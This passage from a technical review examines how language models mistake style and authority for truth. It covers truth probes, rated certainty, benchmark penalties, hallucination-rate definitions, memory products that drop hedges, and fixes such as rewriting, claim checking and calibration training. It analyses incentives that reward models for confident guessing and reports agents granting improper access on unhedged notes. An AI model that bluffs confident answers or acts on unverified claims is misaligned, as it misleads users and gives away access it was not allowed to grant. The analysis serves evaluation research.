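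However, these AUCs compare claims only with others in the same style. If a probe added the same amount to the score of every textbook claim, true or false, the AUCs would not change. Something like this may have happened with one model, for which the best cut-off for separating right from wrong answers ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style. A single cut-off would accept far too many claims in one style or reject far too many in another. To detect a cue effect, a tester also has to compare scores between styles.

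Training on all four styles recovered 0.061 of AUC on the three non-textbook styles and lowered AUC on textbook style by no more than 0.03. Kumar (2026) likewise found in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* that deception probes with AUCs above 0.96 on clean data fell sharply when the data changed, and that training on varied styles fixed some of these failures.

Asking the model directly can work as well as using a probe. In the two larger models, P(True) was about as accurate as the probe and varied less with style. The probe's raw scores were also badly calibrated, with an average calibration error of 0.34. Rescaling them on separate data reduced the error to 0.135.

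### A procedure for testing a truth probe

To test whether a probe detects truth or appearance, a tester can start with the same crossed design used for testing answers, writing true and false versions of each claim in both a formal and an informal style. All four versions must go into the same part of the data, training or test, or the probe could succeed by recognising the claim. In the invented example, a balanced training set makes the style averages equal for true and false claims. This changes the direction from (2, 2.5) to (2, 0), so style no longer affects the score. The same approach works for other features that correlate with truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), adding questions that forced the model to give the opposite answer made a lie probe more robust to misleading features.

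The tester should also train a probe on deliberately unbalanced data, with mostly formal true claims and informal false ones, and test both probes on informal true claims and formal false ones. If the unbalanced probe's AUC falls far below 0.5 while the balanced one's stays high, the activations contain signals of both formality and truth, and the balanced probe has found the signal of truth. If both probes do badly, the tester can try other layers and train a new probe on the reversed set before concluding that the model has no signal of truth. Comparing average scores also helps. In the example, the unbalanced probe scores formal claims 15 points higher than informal ones, but true claims only 4 points higher than false ones. For the balanced probe, the differences are 0 and 4.

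Next, the tester trains a second probe on the same activations to tell formal from informal text, and compares its direction with the truth probe's. The angle between the two directions can be misleading, because most activations hardly vary and add noise. Ying and colleagues found that ordinary similarity between two directions explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while a version that gave more weight to the activations that vary more explained 98%. The tester can check more directly by removing the style direction from the activations and testing the truth probe again. If its AUC falls sharply, the probe was relying on style.

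Measuring plausibility requires a separate probe, since a false claim can be plausible in any style. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes a probe that separated falsehoods people believed in a past era from claims that were false even by that era's standards. The probe's direction was almost unrelated to the truth probe's, which suggests that a model can represent plausibility and truth separately.

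Finally, the tester alters the activations to see whether the model uses either direction. A direction that a probe can read may have no useful effect. When Ying and colleagues shifted Llama's activations along its most general truth direction, the model became slightly worse at favouring correct answers, whereas narrower directions made it better. An effect alone doesn't prove that the model uses a direction to judge truth, because the direction might just make it more likely to write "true". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad guarded against this by measuring how much more an alteration changed the probability of the correct word than the probability of a random word. The tester should apply the truth direction, the style direction and a random direction of the same length to both true and false claims, in both styles. If adding the style direction makes the model accept more false claims when their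 wording stays the same, the model is using appearance to judge them, unless its acceptance of true claims rises just as much. In that case, the direction has only made the model more likely to agree.

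## Checking whether the model's own wording tracks its accuracy

A model can have an accurate internal signal of truth and still write every answer in the same confident tone. Users can't see a chatbot's activations or the other answers it might have given, so the wording is often their only clue to how reliable an answer is. To check whether the wording is a good guide, a tester compares how certain the answers sound with how often they are right.

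### Rating how certain an answer sounds

The tester shows each answer to several readers, or to a judge model, and asks how sure the writer seems to be, from 0% to 100%. The average rating is the answer's expressed certainty. "The library opened in 1962" might get 95%, "It probably opened in 1962" 70%, and "It may have been around 1962, but I'm not sure" 35%. The tester then compares expressed certainty with accuracy and with semantic confidence, the share of the model's sampled answers that agree with its most common one. Take an invented model that answers 300 questions:

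| Questions | Semantic confidence | Accuracy | Expressed certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 88% | 95% |
| 100 | 60% | 61% | 93% |
| 100 | 30% | 28% | 92% |

Semantic confidence is always within 2 points of accuracy, but expressed certainty is 34 points too high on average. The problem is the wording, since repeated sampling does show which answers are doubtful. Suppose another model had the same accuracy and wording, but a semantic confidence of about 93% in every group. Its wording would match its confidence, but both would be wrong, so teaching it to express its confidence faithfully would not improve its wording.

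OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a small example of the first problem. DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, and told to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong. The required format, a day and a month, didn't allow the model to add "probably", but it could have declined to answer.

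Hedging can look well calibrated and still be useless, as when a forecaster predicts the year's average chance of rain every day. A model that wrote "probably" in all 300 answers would look well calibrated if readers took the word to mean 60% likely and about 60% of the answers were correct, but its wording wouldn't help them tell correct answers from wrong ones.

The raters also need checking. A judge model may rate "The library opened in 1962" as less certain than it sounds because the correct year is 1968, which would make the wording appear to track accuracy better than it does. The tester can put true and false dates into the same sentence and check that the ratings stay the same. Rating formal and informal versions of a hedged sentence would show whether raters mistake formality for certainty. In long answers, each claim needs its own rating, since a general warning at the end that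 AI can make mistakes applies equally to every claim.

A model can express doubt by giving less detail, as in OpenAI's example of answering "Sometime in autumn" instead of "September 30". The vaguer answer sounds less informed but is much more likely to be right, so a tester should record how specific each answer is as well as how certain it sounds. Stating a probability isn't always a good alternative. OpenAI gives the example of a model that says it is "1/365 certain" of a birthday.

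### What raters reward

Post-training may partly explain overconfident wording. Many developers have people compare pairs of answers, then train a reward model to predict which answer the raters will choose. The assistant learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and that reward models learn this preference, citing a 2024 paper by Xu and colleagues.

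A rater who prefers confident answers isn't necessarily biased. If an answer is right, a plain statement is more useful than a hedged one. The harm comes when raters can't tell which answers are wrong. Suppose they compare an assertive version of an answer with a hedged version of the same answer. They choose the assertive version 70% of the time if they notice no error, but only 10% of the time if they notice one. If 40% of the answers are wrong and the raters catch half of these errors, they notice an error in 20% of comparisons. The assertive version then wins

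0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 58%

of the time. In the usual kind of reward model, the difference between two scores is the log-odds of the raters' choice, so the assertive version would score ln(0.58 / 0.42) = 0.32 higher. The assistant would gain by dropping its hedges, although two in five of its answers were wrong. For hedging to win, the raters would have to notice errors in more than a third of all the answers, which means catching at least five out of six mistakes.

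These percentages are invented, and the size of the real effect depends on how often raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hedged one. To measure it, a tester would write four versions of each answer, varying truth and assertiveness independently, as with credibility cues, and give all four to raters and reward models. The most informative comparison is between the assertive wrong answer and the hedged right one, because a rater who picks the first is rewarding tone over truth.

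The AI judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested tended to reject answers with invented citations, so not all AI judges prefer whatever sounds most expert. Preference training damaged Mistral-7B's calibration, which fits the idea that raters reward confidence but doesn't show which feature of the preferred answers caused the damage.

### When guessing pays

Test scores can encourage guessing even if nobody cares how an answer sounds. OpenAI proves that on a test that counts only right answers, "I don't know" is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. This also applies to models with web search when the search doesn't settle the question.

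OpenAI examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a judge model to score answers from 1 to 10, and its rubric may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a falsehood. Several of the ten use a language model as the grader, which further encourages bluffing because the grader may occasionally mark a bluff correct.

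A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs t points, and "I don't know" earns 0. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t

This is above zero when p is greater than t / (1 + t). The table applies the rule to an invented model that answers 100 questions. The model has a 95% chance of being right on 60 of them and a 20% chance on the other 40.

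| Penalty t | Guessing pays above | Score if it answers all 100 | Score if it declines the doubtful 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 65 | 57 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 53.3 | 56 |
| 1 | 50% | 30 | 54 |
| 3 | 75% | −40 | 48 |
| 9 | 90% | −250 | 30 |

With no penalty, the model that guesses wins by 8 points. A penalty of a third of a point is enough to reverse the order, because the doubtful answers have less than a 25% chance of being right. (The same penalty removes the gain from blind guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options.)

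OpenAI proposes adding an instruction to each question that tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated target. The penalty for a wrong answer would be the target divided by one minus the target, so a target of 50% means a penalty of 1 and a target of 90% means a penalty of 9. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, a model would improve its expected score by answering whenever its confidence was above 67%.

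Stating the target matters because different uses call for different amounts of caution. If testers hide the penalty for wrong answers, a cautious model and a bold one each do better under some penalties, and developers can argue about which penalty is fair. If testers state it, one model can do best under every penalty by answering fewer questions as the target rises. OpenAI calls this behavioural calibration, and testers can check it without rating the model's wording. At a target of 75%, at least 75% of the model's answers should be right. A model that answers the same questions at 50% and at 90% isn't adjusting to the target, unless it has no answers with confidence between those levels.

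The rule assumes that the model's confidence is accurate. If a model is 90% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time, it will answer when the target is 75% and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. A penalty can encourage a model to act on its doubts, but a tester also has to look at the errors to see whether the model doubts the answers that are likely to be wrong.

Specialised hallucination tests already penalise wrong answers, but OpenAI argues that adding more won't be enough while the main benchmarks reward guessing. A single test could discourage a habit such as starting answers with "Certainly", because dropping it would hardly affect a model's other scores. Declining to guess, however, lowers a model's score on every test that counts only right answers.

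*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version published in Nature, keeps the main argument and renames the proposal. It now calls for "open rubric" versions of existing tests, which state how errors count and so show whether a model adjusts to the stakes. The article's code, *Reproducing the experiments*, tests four leading models on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions under different instructions about when to abstain.

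The arithmetic correctly shows that guessing is the best strategy for a test-taker, but it doesn't show how much of a chatbot's guessing comes from the tests. OpenAI itself writes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. They can have an indirect effect if developers keep whichever version of a model scores highest. Training with checkable rewards can encourage guessing more directly, because a program that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else favours guessing. How much each contributes is an open question, and a developer who penalises wrong final answers has already removed the incentive from that part of the training.

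### How often leading models guess

The company Artificial Analysis tests models on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that the models can decline to answer. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) reports hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published three weeks earlier, reports rates of 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

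It is easy to read 59% as meaning that GPT-6.2 Astra gets most questions wrong, but the rate is not a share of all answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* defines it as

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

Correct answers are missing from the formula. The rate covers only the questions that the model didn't get right, and is the share of those on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. To find how many of all the questions it got wrong, we have to multiply the rate by the share it didn't get right:

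| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |

The last column leaves out partly correct answers, which are probably few. The accuracy of Opus 5.5 follows from its score of 48 on the test's index, which adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer (Artificial Analysis, 2025). GPT-6.2 Astra was second to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, so it presumably got at least 65% of the questions right, which would mean it got at most about 21% wrong.

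The website Live in the Future seems to have made this mistake with an older model, GPT-5.5, when it reported 1.51 false answers for every correct one. That figure matches the model's hallucination rate of 86% divided by its accuracy of 57%. But the 86% applies only to the 43% of questions the model didn't answer correctly. At those rates, it gave false answers to 37% of all questions, or about 0.65 for every correct one.

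The last column of the table is the most useful for deciding whether to believe an answer. On questions like these, about one in five of Opus 5.5's answers would be wrong, compared with one in 14 for Carbon. But Opus 5.5 also gave more correct answers, and Argon left about half the questions without a full answer. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and on an earlier version of the test, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The rate also misses lucky guesses. If a model guesses on 40 questions and gets 10 right, only the 30 wrong answers can raise its rate. Two models' rates are also hard to compare, because each covers only the questions that model didn't answer correctly. A better-informed model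 has fewer of these, and they are probably harder.

Rates can change quickly between versions. On the earlier questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest rise in accuracy, so most of the improvement must have come from the newer model declining more often. In October, the company removed public questions and those that had become too easy (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so earlier rates aren't directly comparable with current ones. A newer or more accurate model isn't necessarily more likely to decline when it doesn't know the answer. On the current questions, the rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and it also rose from Argon to Carbon even though accuracy improved by 10 points.

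Different measures also share the same name. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, a few hours later, 2%. Artificial Analysis reported 51% for the same model. Rates this far apart almost certainly come from different questions or different denominators, and a reader can't compare them without knowing which.

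The company's overall ranking of models no longer rewards blind guessing on this test. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* sets out a weight of 10% for accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% for a low hallucination rate. If u is the share of questions a model doesn't get right and h is its hallucination rate, one more guess raises its expected score when its confidence is above

1 / (2u + 1 − h)

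The bar is 50% for Argon, 58% for Carbon and 84% for Opus 5.5. It is higher for Opus 5.5 because that model has fewer questions left in the denominator, so each extra error raises its rate by more. This partly meets what OpenAI asked for in 2025, but the bar differs between models and doesn't appear in the questions. Avoiding wrong answers also makes up only a twentieth of the ranking.

None of these figures measures wording. The formula sorts responses into correct, partly correct, incorrect and not attempted, with no separate category for hedged wrong answers. If two models both had a rate of 50%, one could give its doubtful answers with a warning while the other stated them as fact. To tell them apart, a tester would have to rate the wording of the wrong answers.

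A model can also present its work well and still guess often. Artificial Analysis also has models produce reports and other office documents, and scores presentation separately from analysis. In September, GPT-5.6 Sol led all models on presentation, although it had a hallucination rate of 92% on the factual questions. GPT-6 Astra did better on analysis and guessed less, but scored lower on presentation. This comparison covers only two models and different tasks, so it gives no reason to think that better layout causes guessing. But someone who judged the two models by how their documents looked would have trusted the one that guessed more on factual questions.

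### How readers respond

Overconfident wording may not mislead readers who have learned to discount a chatbot that always sounds sure. A tester can check this by asking readers how likely each answer is to be right and comparing their estimates with the model's accuracy. If readers gave all 300 of the invented model's answers 80%, they would have discounted its tone a little, but their estimates would still be 21 points too high on average and 52 points too high for the worst group. Their estimates for the best group would be 8 points too low, and a general warning to trust the model less would make that error larger.

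An experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar suggests that a chatbot's conversational style can raise trust in false advice. According to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), the researchers told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list and got an answer containing false information, written in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People who got the more conversational answers found the information more credible, even when it was blatantly wrong.

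Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", their term for people's tendency to assume that a machine lacks human intuition and judgment. Sundar adds that a conversational answer seems tailored to the person who asked. Neither explanation depends on the chatbot sounding certain. A friendly answer can still be full of hedges, so the experiment is evidence about conversational style but not direct evidence about expressed certainty. It also included no true answers for comparison, so the friendly style may only have made readers trust all advice more, good or bad.

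The experiment also varied how people were prompted to check. Participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, had to click a verification button before going on, could click one if they chose, or saw no prompt. The icon alone didn't lower trust. A warning that is the same for every answer gives readers no information about which answers to doubt. Trust fell only among those who clicked a button, and nearly half of the participants checked the answer when they had the option. Where clicking was optional, the drop may partly reflect who clicked, since people who already doubted the answer had more reason to check it. The icon result doesn't have this problem, because participants didn't choose whether to see the icon.

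### Hedges that disappear in storage

Even a well-hedged statement can lose its hedge before anyone acts on it. Many AI agents keep a memory between conversations, and some memory products use a language model to rewrite each conversation as a list of short facts. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested two of these products, mem0 and LangMem, on five casual remarks, such as one that a user had mentioned a promotion for someone called Alice. Both products stored all five as a flat statement that Alice was an administrator. A simple store that kept the original sentences preserved the tentative phrasing. When Kwon tried four different language models for mem0's rewriting, each removed the hedge from at least four of the five remarks.

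He then tested the consequence with an agent that decides who may use a computer system. It could grant a request, deny it or pass it to a person. Alice was in fact only a viewer, with the lowest level of access, but a note in the prompt made her an administrator. The table gives the share of requests that the agent wrongly granted:

| Wording of the note | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
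|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, with "a user states" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Alice is probably an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| Rumour has it Alice is an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The repeated 81% reflects the mix of requests in the test, because the agents in effect granted every improper request that an administrator's access would cover. They granted far fewer when the note contained a hedge, so a memory product that removes the hedge makes the agent less cautious.

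Some hedges had little effect. "Alice is reportedly an admin" led four of the five models to grant as many requests as the flat statement did. Kwon examined the written reasons for 19 of these grants from each of three models. GPT-4o mini and Llama never treated "reportedly" as a sign of doubt. Sonnet pointed out in 18 of its 19 that the information was unverified but granted the request anyway, much as some models had done with the impossible statistics. GPT-5.4, one of the newer models he tried, wrongly granted only about 5% of requests when the note was hearsay.

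Kwon concludes that agents respond to how confidently a claim is phrased and not to its source, since a note that falsely claimed to come from an official "system of record" did no better than a bare statement. But the bare statement had already succeeded on every request it could, so citing an official source could not have improved the result. Better evidence for the conclusion is that attributing the claim to an ordinary user made a large difference only for Haiku. The conclusion is compatible with Schuster and colleagues' finding that models prefer official sources, because their models chose between two conflicting claims, while Kwon's agents had only one.

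The problem can arise without any false statement. In another test, someone correctly said that Alice was an administrator, and she later lost that access. When the same conversation included the correction, both products updated their notes and the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, granted none of 16 improper requests. When the change happened outside the conversation, the products kept the old fact without marking it as out of date, and the agent granted 69% of the requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. A hedge might have led the agent to ask a person, though the old information would still have been wrong. Sonnet granted nothing when the note said "probably".

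Kwon's most direct evidence that the rewriting matters comes from changing the rewriting model's instructions. When the model was told to keep a speaker's hedges, wrong grants fell from 45% to 10%, and the share of requests that the agent passed to a person rose from 35% to 70%. Confident, well-founded statements stayed confident, and the agent still acted on them. All these scenarios are small and artificial, with as few as four conversations per condition, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often real assistants lose a hedge that matters.

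## Reducing reliance on appearance and checking that it worked

Telling a memory product to keep a speaker's hedges was a good fix because it reduced the agent's reliance on rumours but not on well-founded statements. Any remedy for misplaced trust should likewise make the model accept fewer false claims without an equal loss of true ones.

### More cautious or more discerning

Take the invented model that accepts 95% of true claims and 45% of false ones in authoritative format. Suppose a developer adds a warning to the prompt, and acceptance falls to 80% and 25%:

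| Authoritative format | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy if half are true | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 95% | 45% | 75% | 1.77 | −0.76 |
| After the warning | 80% | 25% | 77.5% | 1.52 | −0.08 |
| More caution, same discernment | 86% | 25% | 81% | 1.77 | −0.21 |

The model now repeats fewer falsehoods and is slightly more accurate, but its d′ has dropped, which means it has become worse at telling true claims from false ones. It has also become warier of claims in general, although the change looks selective because acceptance has fallen by 20 points for false claims and only 15 for true ones.

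The last row explains the conflict by showing a model that has only raised its threshold, until it accepts 25% of false claims. Its d′ is still 1.77, so z(H) = 1.77 + z(0.25) = 1.10, and it accepts 86% of true claims. The warned model accepts 80%, six percentage points fewer than if it had only raised its threshold. Its accuracy still rose because it had been accepting claims far too readily, so almost any added caution would have helped. If the evidence for false claims varies less than the evidence for true ones, as Cacioli's measurements suggest it can, raising the threshold alone would have rejected even fewer true claims, and the warning would compare even less favorably.

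A tester would need about 600 true and 600 false claims in each condition for a drop of 0.25 in d′ to reach two standard errors. Fewer would be enough if the tester used the same claims before and after the repair. Real warnings can do better than this one. The checklist in the workplace chat made Claude Opus 4.5 more discerning as well as more reluctant.

### Rewriting in neutral style

If appearance misleads a model, one remedy is to have a program rewrite each passage in plain, neutral prose before the model judges it. In the invented corpus of formal and informal claims, this would reduce the style-only model's accuracy to chance and would not affect the content-only model.

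Neutral rewriting seems to do little harm to ordinary articles. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, tested three older open models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on three collections of real and fake news. GPT-3.5 had rewritten the articles in four tones. The neutral and "objective and professional" versions changed the models' calibration error by between −0.03 and +0.10. The sensational and emotional versions raised it by 0.22 to 0.40 and cut accuracy to 58–83% of its original level, while the models stayed confident. (The team didn't check whether such prose would also have hurt the models on an unrelated task, such as naming an article's topic.)

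To test the remedy, someone would still have to turn the sensational versions back into neutral prose and see whether the verdicts recovered. Neutral rewriting may also mislead the model, because a neutral tone is itself a credibility cue. Another part of the same study rewrote fake articles in the style of CNN or the New York Times and real ones in the style of the National Enquirer or The Sun. The most damaging combination cut accuracy to between 31% and 41%, worse than guessing. Rewriting every article neutrally makes the comparison between them fairer, but it also makes the fake ones look more like mainstream news, and the model may become more likely to judge all of the articles true.

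A finding that Singh and colleagues call preliminary suggests that much of the loss in accuracy came from restyling the real articles. For Llama 3 on one collection, accuracy was about 37% when real articles imitated the National Enquirer and about 59% when they imitated The Sun, whichever reputable outlet the fakes imitated. Accuracy was also lower with the National Enquirer on the other two collections. A fix therefore has to help models recognize true claims that look doubtful as well as false ones that look sound.

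Studies of AI judges give some direct evidence about the effect of putting texts into one style. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judge models preferred answers with formatting such as headings and lists to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted answer 73–97% of the time, while two human readers chose it 57% of the time. Giving all answers the same format would remove that influence. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), rewriting two models' answers in one shared style reduced the models' preference for their own answers, from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. The shared style was an "attractive" one, so using the same style for every answer may matter more than using a neutral style.

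Many errors have causes other than appearance and remain after rewriting. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 student solutions for which an AI judge's grades had been badly wrong and put them into a standard format. The grades were still badly wrong for 88.9% of them. Rewriting genuine entertainment news as hard news also didn't help GPT-5.2. Lai offers a partial explanation. In about 41% of 85 false accusations by GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, the model had treated claims about someone's private life as impossible to verify, and the claims are still about private life after the tone changes.

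Rewriting can also remove useful warnings, as the memory products did with hedges. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) describes software that uses word lists to compare each rewritten sentence with its source and flag what is missing. On texts not used to build the lists, they found 94% of negations but only 66% of hedges and 49% of attributions, because English has so many ways to express doubt or credit a speaker. Asking a language model about each sentence raised the share found by 17 percentage points for hedges and 15 for attributions.

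*Sounding vs. Being an Expert*, by Maraia, Zanzotto and Ranaldi, distinguishes a speaker's stated credentials from expert-sounding language. A neutral rewrite removes the expert-sounding language but may leave a credential such as "a Harvard professor" in place. Whether to delete the credential too is a separate decision, because deleting it would remove the cue but also any real evidence it carried.

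### Checking claims one at a time

A program can split a passage into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and look for outside evidence on each. It checks a claim and its citation separately, so a false claim can't pass just because its citation looks sound. The passage's presentation matters less because the verdict depends on the evidence, but a model still has to read that evidence and may trust a page because it is well presented.

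Every claim needs its own search, and errors in checking accumulate. Suppose the check wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and its errors are independent. A system that discards a passage after one rejection would then lose about 40% of passages with ten claims, all true (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Reporting a verdict for each claim is safer.

The outside evidence may itself be false, as the early web pages about bixonimania were. *MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for systems that answer from retrieved documents. It maps which claims in the documents support or contradict one another, then either gives the model a consistent set supported by several sources or has it ignore the documents and answer from memory. The paper reports that this restores accuracy even when all the retrieved evidence is polluted. Presumably many of the correct answers in that case come from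 the model's memory, so the defence would be weaker on subjects the model doesn't know. Copies of one source could also pass for independent support. A checker needs a third verdict, "no independent evidence", for a claim like the one about bixonimania.

When a decision has clear criteria, a fixed rule can make it instead of the model. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, had models extract facts into set fields and a short program decide from those fields. In one of their examples, a model advised buying a company's shares when the report came from "JP Morgan's top analyst" and holding them when it came from a retail investor's blog, though the financial figures were identical. With the set fields, both reports were recorded as "fundamentals: strong", so the program's decision was to buy in both cases.

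Across nine models, the method reduced the share of decisions that changed with the wording by a median of 49%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell from 5.3% to 0.2%, but GPT-5.2's rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because it filled in the fields inconsistently. The starting rates were already small, and in a control test, trivial edits such as a change of punctuation altered about 5% of decisions. The method did worst where the fields left room for judgment. In education, wording almost never changed decisions when models decided freely, but it changed 16.3% of them under the fixed rule.

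Consistency is also not enough to show that a repair worked. A program that always advised holding the shares would be consistent, but its advice would not depend on the company's finances or the analyst's title.

### When a user and a database disagree

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, applied claim-by-claim checking to cases where a user's message and a retrieved passage gave different answers to the same question, and one of them was wrong. Six older models were misled more often when the user was wrong than when the passage was. The team calls this authority bias, though the user claimed no expertise.

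The models could hardly tell which passage to believe. When told which text came from the user, five of them picked the more credible one 49–59% of the time, close to guessing. Given only the correct passage, they answered correctly 88–94% of the time. The team therefore added outside help in three steps:

1. A language model compares the two texts sentence by sentence and finds pairs that concern the same matter but contradict each other.
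2. A program splits those sentences into atomic claims, searches the web for each, and scores the two texts by the evidence it finds.
3. The final prompt gives the model both texts, their scores and a statement of which source is more reliable.

On the hardest conflicts, where the wrong answer was a plausible substitute of the same type, Llama 3 8B had answered wrongly 21.5% of the time when the user was wrong and 6.1% when the database was. The bias, which is the difference between these rates, fell from 15.4 points to 5.3 with the added steps. A smaller bias doesn't by itself prove better judgment, since it would also shrink if the model made more errors when the database was wrong. This happened when models were asked to reason step by step about which source to trust. They followed wrong users less but wrong databases more. Li and colleagues report that their own method reduced both kinds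 of error, which is better evidence of improved judgment.

The method took about 4.3 seconds per question, compared with 0.4 for step-by-step prompting. The test also suited the method well because the original passages came from Wikipedia, so a web search had a good chance of finding the right answer. If the search finds a widely copied error, the final prompt will label the wrong source as the reliable one.

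### Steering a model away from experts

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Expert* (since retitled *Who Endorsed It?*), tried to change how the model itself responds to authority. They gave 11 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine. Someone in the prompt endorsed the right answer or a wrong one, and that person's expertise had four levels. Phi-4-Reasoning scored 69.5% on one set of medical questions without an endorsement. With one, its accuracy was:

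| Who endorsed an answer | Endorsement right | Endorsement wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | 68.8% | 68.2% |
| Third-year medical student | 74.1% | 66.5% |
| Chief medical resident | 84.2% | 59.8% |
| Board-certified physician | 98.1% | 31.6% |

The more expert the source, the more its wrong endorsements lowered accuracy and its right ones raised it. Most of the other models showed a similar pattern, but some baselines look unreliable. Phi-4, for example, scored only 29.2% on another medical set, and its accuracy rose by 10.7 points when a physician endorsed a wrong answer.

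To reduce the deference, Mammen and colleagues wrote correct answers to 100 questions in the style of each level of expertise, so that only the style differed. They subtracted the average activations for the least expert style from those for the most expert, which gave a direction like those that truth probes use. Removing this direction while the models answered raised accuracy when an expert endorsed a wrong answer. Adding it made the models defer more to people with less expertise. A direction built from writing style changed how the models responded to a job title, which suggests that the models represent the two in related ways.

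The published steering results cover questions with a wrong endorsement and questions with none, where the team reports little effect. They don't cover questions with a correct endorsement, so they can't show whether steering makes the model reject only the wrong ones. If steering made Phi-4-Reasoning ignore the physician entirely, its accuracy would return to 69.5% in both cases, a gain of 38 points when the physician is wrong and a loss of 29 when the physician is right. Overall accuracy would improve only if physicians were right less than 57% of the time. Steering also requires access to the model's activations.

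### Training for calibrated confidence

Some remedies adjust how confident a model is and leave its reasons alone. The standard one is temperature scaling. It divides the model's raw score z for each possible answer by a number τ, fitted on questions with known answers, before turning the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = e^(z(i)/τ) / Σ e^(z(j)/τ)

Suppose an overconfident version of the style-only model assigns 94% confidence to formal claims and 31% to informal ones. For a true-or-false judgment, a τ of 2 halves the log-odds, which brings the confidences to 80% and 40%, matching the shares of formal and informal claims that are true in the invented corpus. The calibration error falls from 0.12 to 0, but the AUC stays at 0.71 because the model still ignores content. Correcting each group separately can do better only if the groups separate claims by content.

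*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness of τ, that a value fitted on one set of questions often fails on another. Its method, CALM, retrains the model and replaces τ with a separate adjustment for each token in the vocabulary. The lower of its two levels trains the model to answer correctly under the current adjustments. The upper level uses separate questions to choose adjustments that increase entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. A model that gives four options 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% has an entropy of 0.17, while one that gives them 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% has 0.94. The upper level needs no answer key because it rests on the assumption that the model is overconfident.

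The team trained four models on general instructions and tested them on multiple-choice exams:

| Model | Calibration error before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.105 | 66.8% | 64.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.038 | 44.7% | 45.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.088 | 59.7% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.082 | 59.8% | 51.6% |

The largest gain in calibration came with an eight-point loss in accuracy. Llama also lost nearly six points on five general language tests. None of the tests varied style separately from truth. Higher entropy makes a model less confident but does not train it to rely on content rather than style. CALM, like temperature scaling, could therefore produce a well-calibrated model that judges claims only by their style.

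Reinforcement learning can reward accuracy and calibration together. In the method of *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the model reasons, answers and states a confidence q. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) sets out the reward, in which C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

R = C − (q − C)²

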